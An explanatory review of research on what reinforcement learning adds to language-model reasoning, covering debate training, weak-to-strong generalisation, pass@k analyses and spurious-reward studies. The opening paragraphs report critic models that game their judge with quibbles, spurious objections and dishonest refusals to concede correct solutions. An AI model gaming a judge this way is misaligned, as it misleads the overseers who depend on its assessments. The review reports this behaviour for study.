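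The critic's arguments were often poor. It sometimes identified real gaps, but at other times it quibbled over the wording of the problem or demanded a verdict in capital letters. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When critiques had no length limit, the critic won on almost every problem, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic because developers would keep only the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate.

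The critic could do better than these critiques suggest. In separate runs, the researchers rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So the bad critiques partly reflect what persuaded this judge.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), which used a Qwen model. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A solver can still learn from an unreliable judge's rewards, because many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If a hostile critic cuts the reward to 0.2 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, right answers still score above that average.

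According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think Wells and others limited its chain of thought to 768 tokens for this reason. Some of the model's improvement may therefore have come from learning to fit its work within that limit.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, so its accuracy started much lower, and then trained it as before. The solver came to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. Much of the rise came from recovering an ability the model had from the start, rather than from new learning.

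### Students that outperform their teachers

Training on a weaker model's answers can also bring out existing ability. Burns and others (2023) trained a strong model only on labels from a weaker one and found that it could outperform its teacher. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher.

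*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) attributes the "performance gap recovered" measure to Burns and others. In their version, the floor is the teacher's own score and the ceiling is the student's score when trained with correct labels. If the judge's 66.7% is the floor in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the baseline recovers $(72.6-66.7)/(77.3-66.7)\approx 56\%$ of the gap and debate recovers about three-quarters. The same runs gave 45% with a different floor, so readers need to know the floor to interpret the figure.

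One explanation is that the student already has the ability and the labels only indicate which task to do. Suppose a teacher gets one addition in ten wrong at random. A student that can already add will match 90% of the labels by adding correctly, and could match the rest only by memorising them. If the teacher instead always forgets to carry, the labels follow a different rule, which the student may learn.

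Theoretical work supports this emphasis on imperfect copying. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies students that stop training before they imitate too many of the teacher's mistakes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines how quickly errors fall as the amount of data grows. In its simplified setting, the student's errors can always fall faster than the teacher's if the teacher is badly tuned and its errors come mainly from chance variation, but not if the teacher is optimally tuned.

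Newer training methods avoid having a strong model directly imitate a weak one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that such copying lowers the strong model's performance towards the weak model's. Its method instead takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the strong model. *Allspark* (2026) uses a related method, which rewards the strong model for changes like those that reinforcement learning made to a weak one.

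A student that outperforms its teacher didn't necessarily have the ability beforehand. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* considers a teacher and a student that both use the same form of linear regression, so the student has no advantage in size or earlier training. The student sees too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly, and this limit alone can make it more accurate than the teacher. The GPT-4 result is better evidence of existing ability, because labels from a GPT-2-level model could hardly have taught GPT-4 skills that GPT-2 lacked.

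### Counting solutions over many attempts

A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It may teach a model to solve new problems, or only make it more likely to produce solutions that the base model already produces occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

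$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a probability of $1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$ of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Researchers estimate this probability for $k$ attempts, called pass@$k$, from recorded attempts with the same formula as faithful@$k$, counting correct answers instead of mentions of a hint. If one of four recorded attempts succeeds, three of the six possible pairs exclude it, so the estimated pass@2 is $1-3/6=0.5$.

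Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows percentage scores from one run on Omni-MATH problems, starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

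| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% on the 821 new problems is a net loss of about 43 problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its limits. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought did consistently better than its base model, so pass@$k$ can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

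With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six.

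Even this check missed errors in one of the two base-model solutions printed as correct, which reaches the right answer, 73, because two errors cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. It had set up the right equation, so it wasn't purely guessing, but a strict check of each step would reject the solution.

Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions. This evidence comes from two problems and relies on perplexity, which averages over every token in a response and so can hide a few unlikely tokens that the solution depends on.

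### The tokens that training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of tokens accounted for most of the accuracy gained from training. They had a small Qwen base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used its trained version's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain the trained model achieved alone (19.3% accuracy).

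Zhang and colleagues also sampled from the base model in a way that exaggerates its existing preferences. This recovered roughly a fifth of the gain from training on easier problems and none on AIME, so training had done more than sharpen those preferences on the hard problems.

Starting each response with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain from training. But inserting "Wait" at fixed places to imitate the trained model's self-checking cut accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model uses "Wait" often and does better, apparently because it has learned where a check is useful.

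The mixed system also did well over many attempts, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Training had evidently taught useful choices that didn't raise the trained model's own pass@256, perhaps because its attempts were too alike. The mixed system's lead over the base model was just within the margin of error, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it proves new reasoning paths exist.

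### Whether training can go beyond the base model

During training, a model needs an occasional success to learn from. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and the reward for each attempt depends on how it compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 15%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training therefore stalls on problems that need new patterns of reasoning, and proposes training on a planned sequence of problems instead.

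Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model, and Liu and others argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. But longer training alone is evidently not enough, since pass@256 fell steadily during Yue and colleagues' 450-step run.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right with probability $0.3^{10}\approx 0.000006$, and even 256 attempts would give it only a 0.15% chance of succeeding at least once. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem on its first attempt 35% of the time. Since the model could already do each step some of the time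 but almost never all ten together, whether it has gained a new ability depends largely on how the term is defined.

In work from later in 2026, the answer depends on the starting model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls the general question ill-posed and asks instead whether a model already knows the individual steps and ever combines them into a full solution. In its experiments on artificial tasks, rewarding correct answers helped only models that already succeeded sometimes. Knowing the steps was not enough, but once researchers had taught a model to combine them, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

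Two other papers suggest that training mostly reorganises abilities the model already has. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 low-level skills in models that operate a computer through text commands. Skills that tended to occur together before training still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved arithmetic results without reshaping the model's internal representations of errors.

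Ordinary training seems mostly to make small open models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. The experiments on combining steps show that training can also help models solve problems the base model couldn't. Outsiders can't check whether the same pattern holds for the systems that proved open conjectures in 2026, because they can't draw thousands of attempts from those systems' base models.

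A claim that a solution is "already present" in a model should also say how many attempts the model needs to find it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so it matters whether the base model finds one in 256 attempts or would need more than anyone could run.

### Random and wrong rewards

Training can work even with useless rewards, which is a further reason to think that it draws on existing ability. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500.

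| What the training rewarded | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from them to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasoned in program code without running it, and with random rewards the share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2.

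*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from incorrect rewards to contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the problems used in its own training runs are not among the listed sources of Qwen's training data, and argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. But this reply doesn't cover the test problems, which could still have leaked.

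The starting scores may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format made Qwen's base models much less accurate. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised scores and found that they didn't match. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have been recovery from a bad prompt.

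Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that contamination and clipping can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked, and two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. They then trained both versions on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. With responses from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained. The effect therefore depends on how far a model's pre-training has progressed as well as on its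 family.

The prompt also affected the results. Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%.

These best runs should be interpreted with caution. Random rewards push a model in random directions, so a researcher who picks the best of 32 runs by checking the answers is using information about correctness that the rewards did not contain. The average gains are a fairer measure, and they are much smaller. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause of the effect unresolved, because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

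### What gains in reward, accuracy and pass@k show

A higher reward shows only that a model has got better at satisfying a particular scorer. Testing on new problems doesn't rule out tricks, because they can carry over too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, rewards from the judge carried over to held-out problems better than rewards from the answer key. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Even when a model is rewarded for correct answers, its training score can overstate its improvement. Between steps 150 and 450 of Yue and colleagues' run, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones.

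Higher accuracy on new problems shows that a model has become more reliable at solving them. To show that it learned this from the reward, researchers also need runs with random rewards, a properly prompted starting model and more than one model family. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with tasks that have checkable answers. Higher accuracy also doesn't establish that the written steps matter. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by cutting chains of thought short and by asking a second model to infer the answer from the chain. It concludes that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that the answer depends on the chain or that a reader can verify the answer from the chain.

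A higher pass@$k$ at large $k$ is the best of these signs that training has enabled a model to solve new problems, if someone checks the solutions as well as the answers. If pass@$k$ stays flat, the model may still have learned something, as Zhang and colleagues' mixed system shows. A flat result is also evidence about where an ability came from, rather than whether the model has it. A base model that writes a sound solution in 2% of its attempts has solved the problem in those attempts, and if Yue and colleagues are right, it learned to do this in pre-training.
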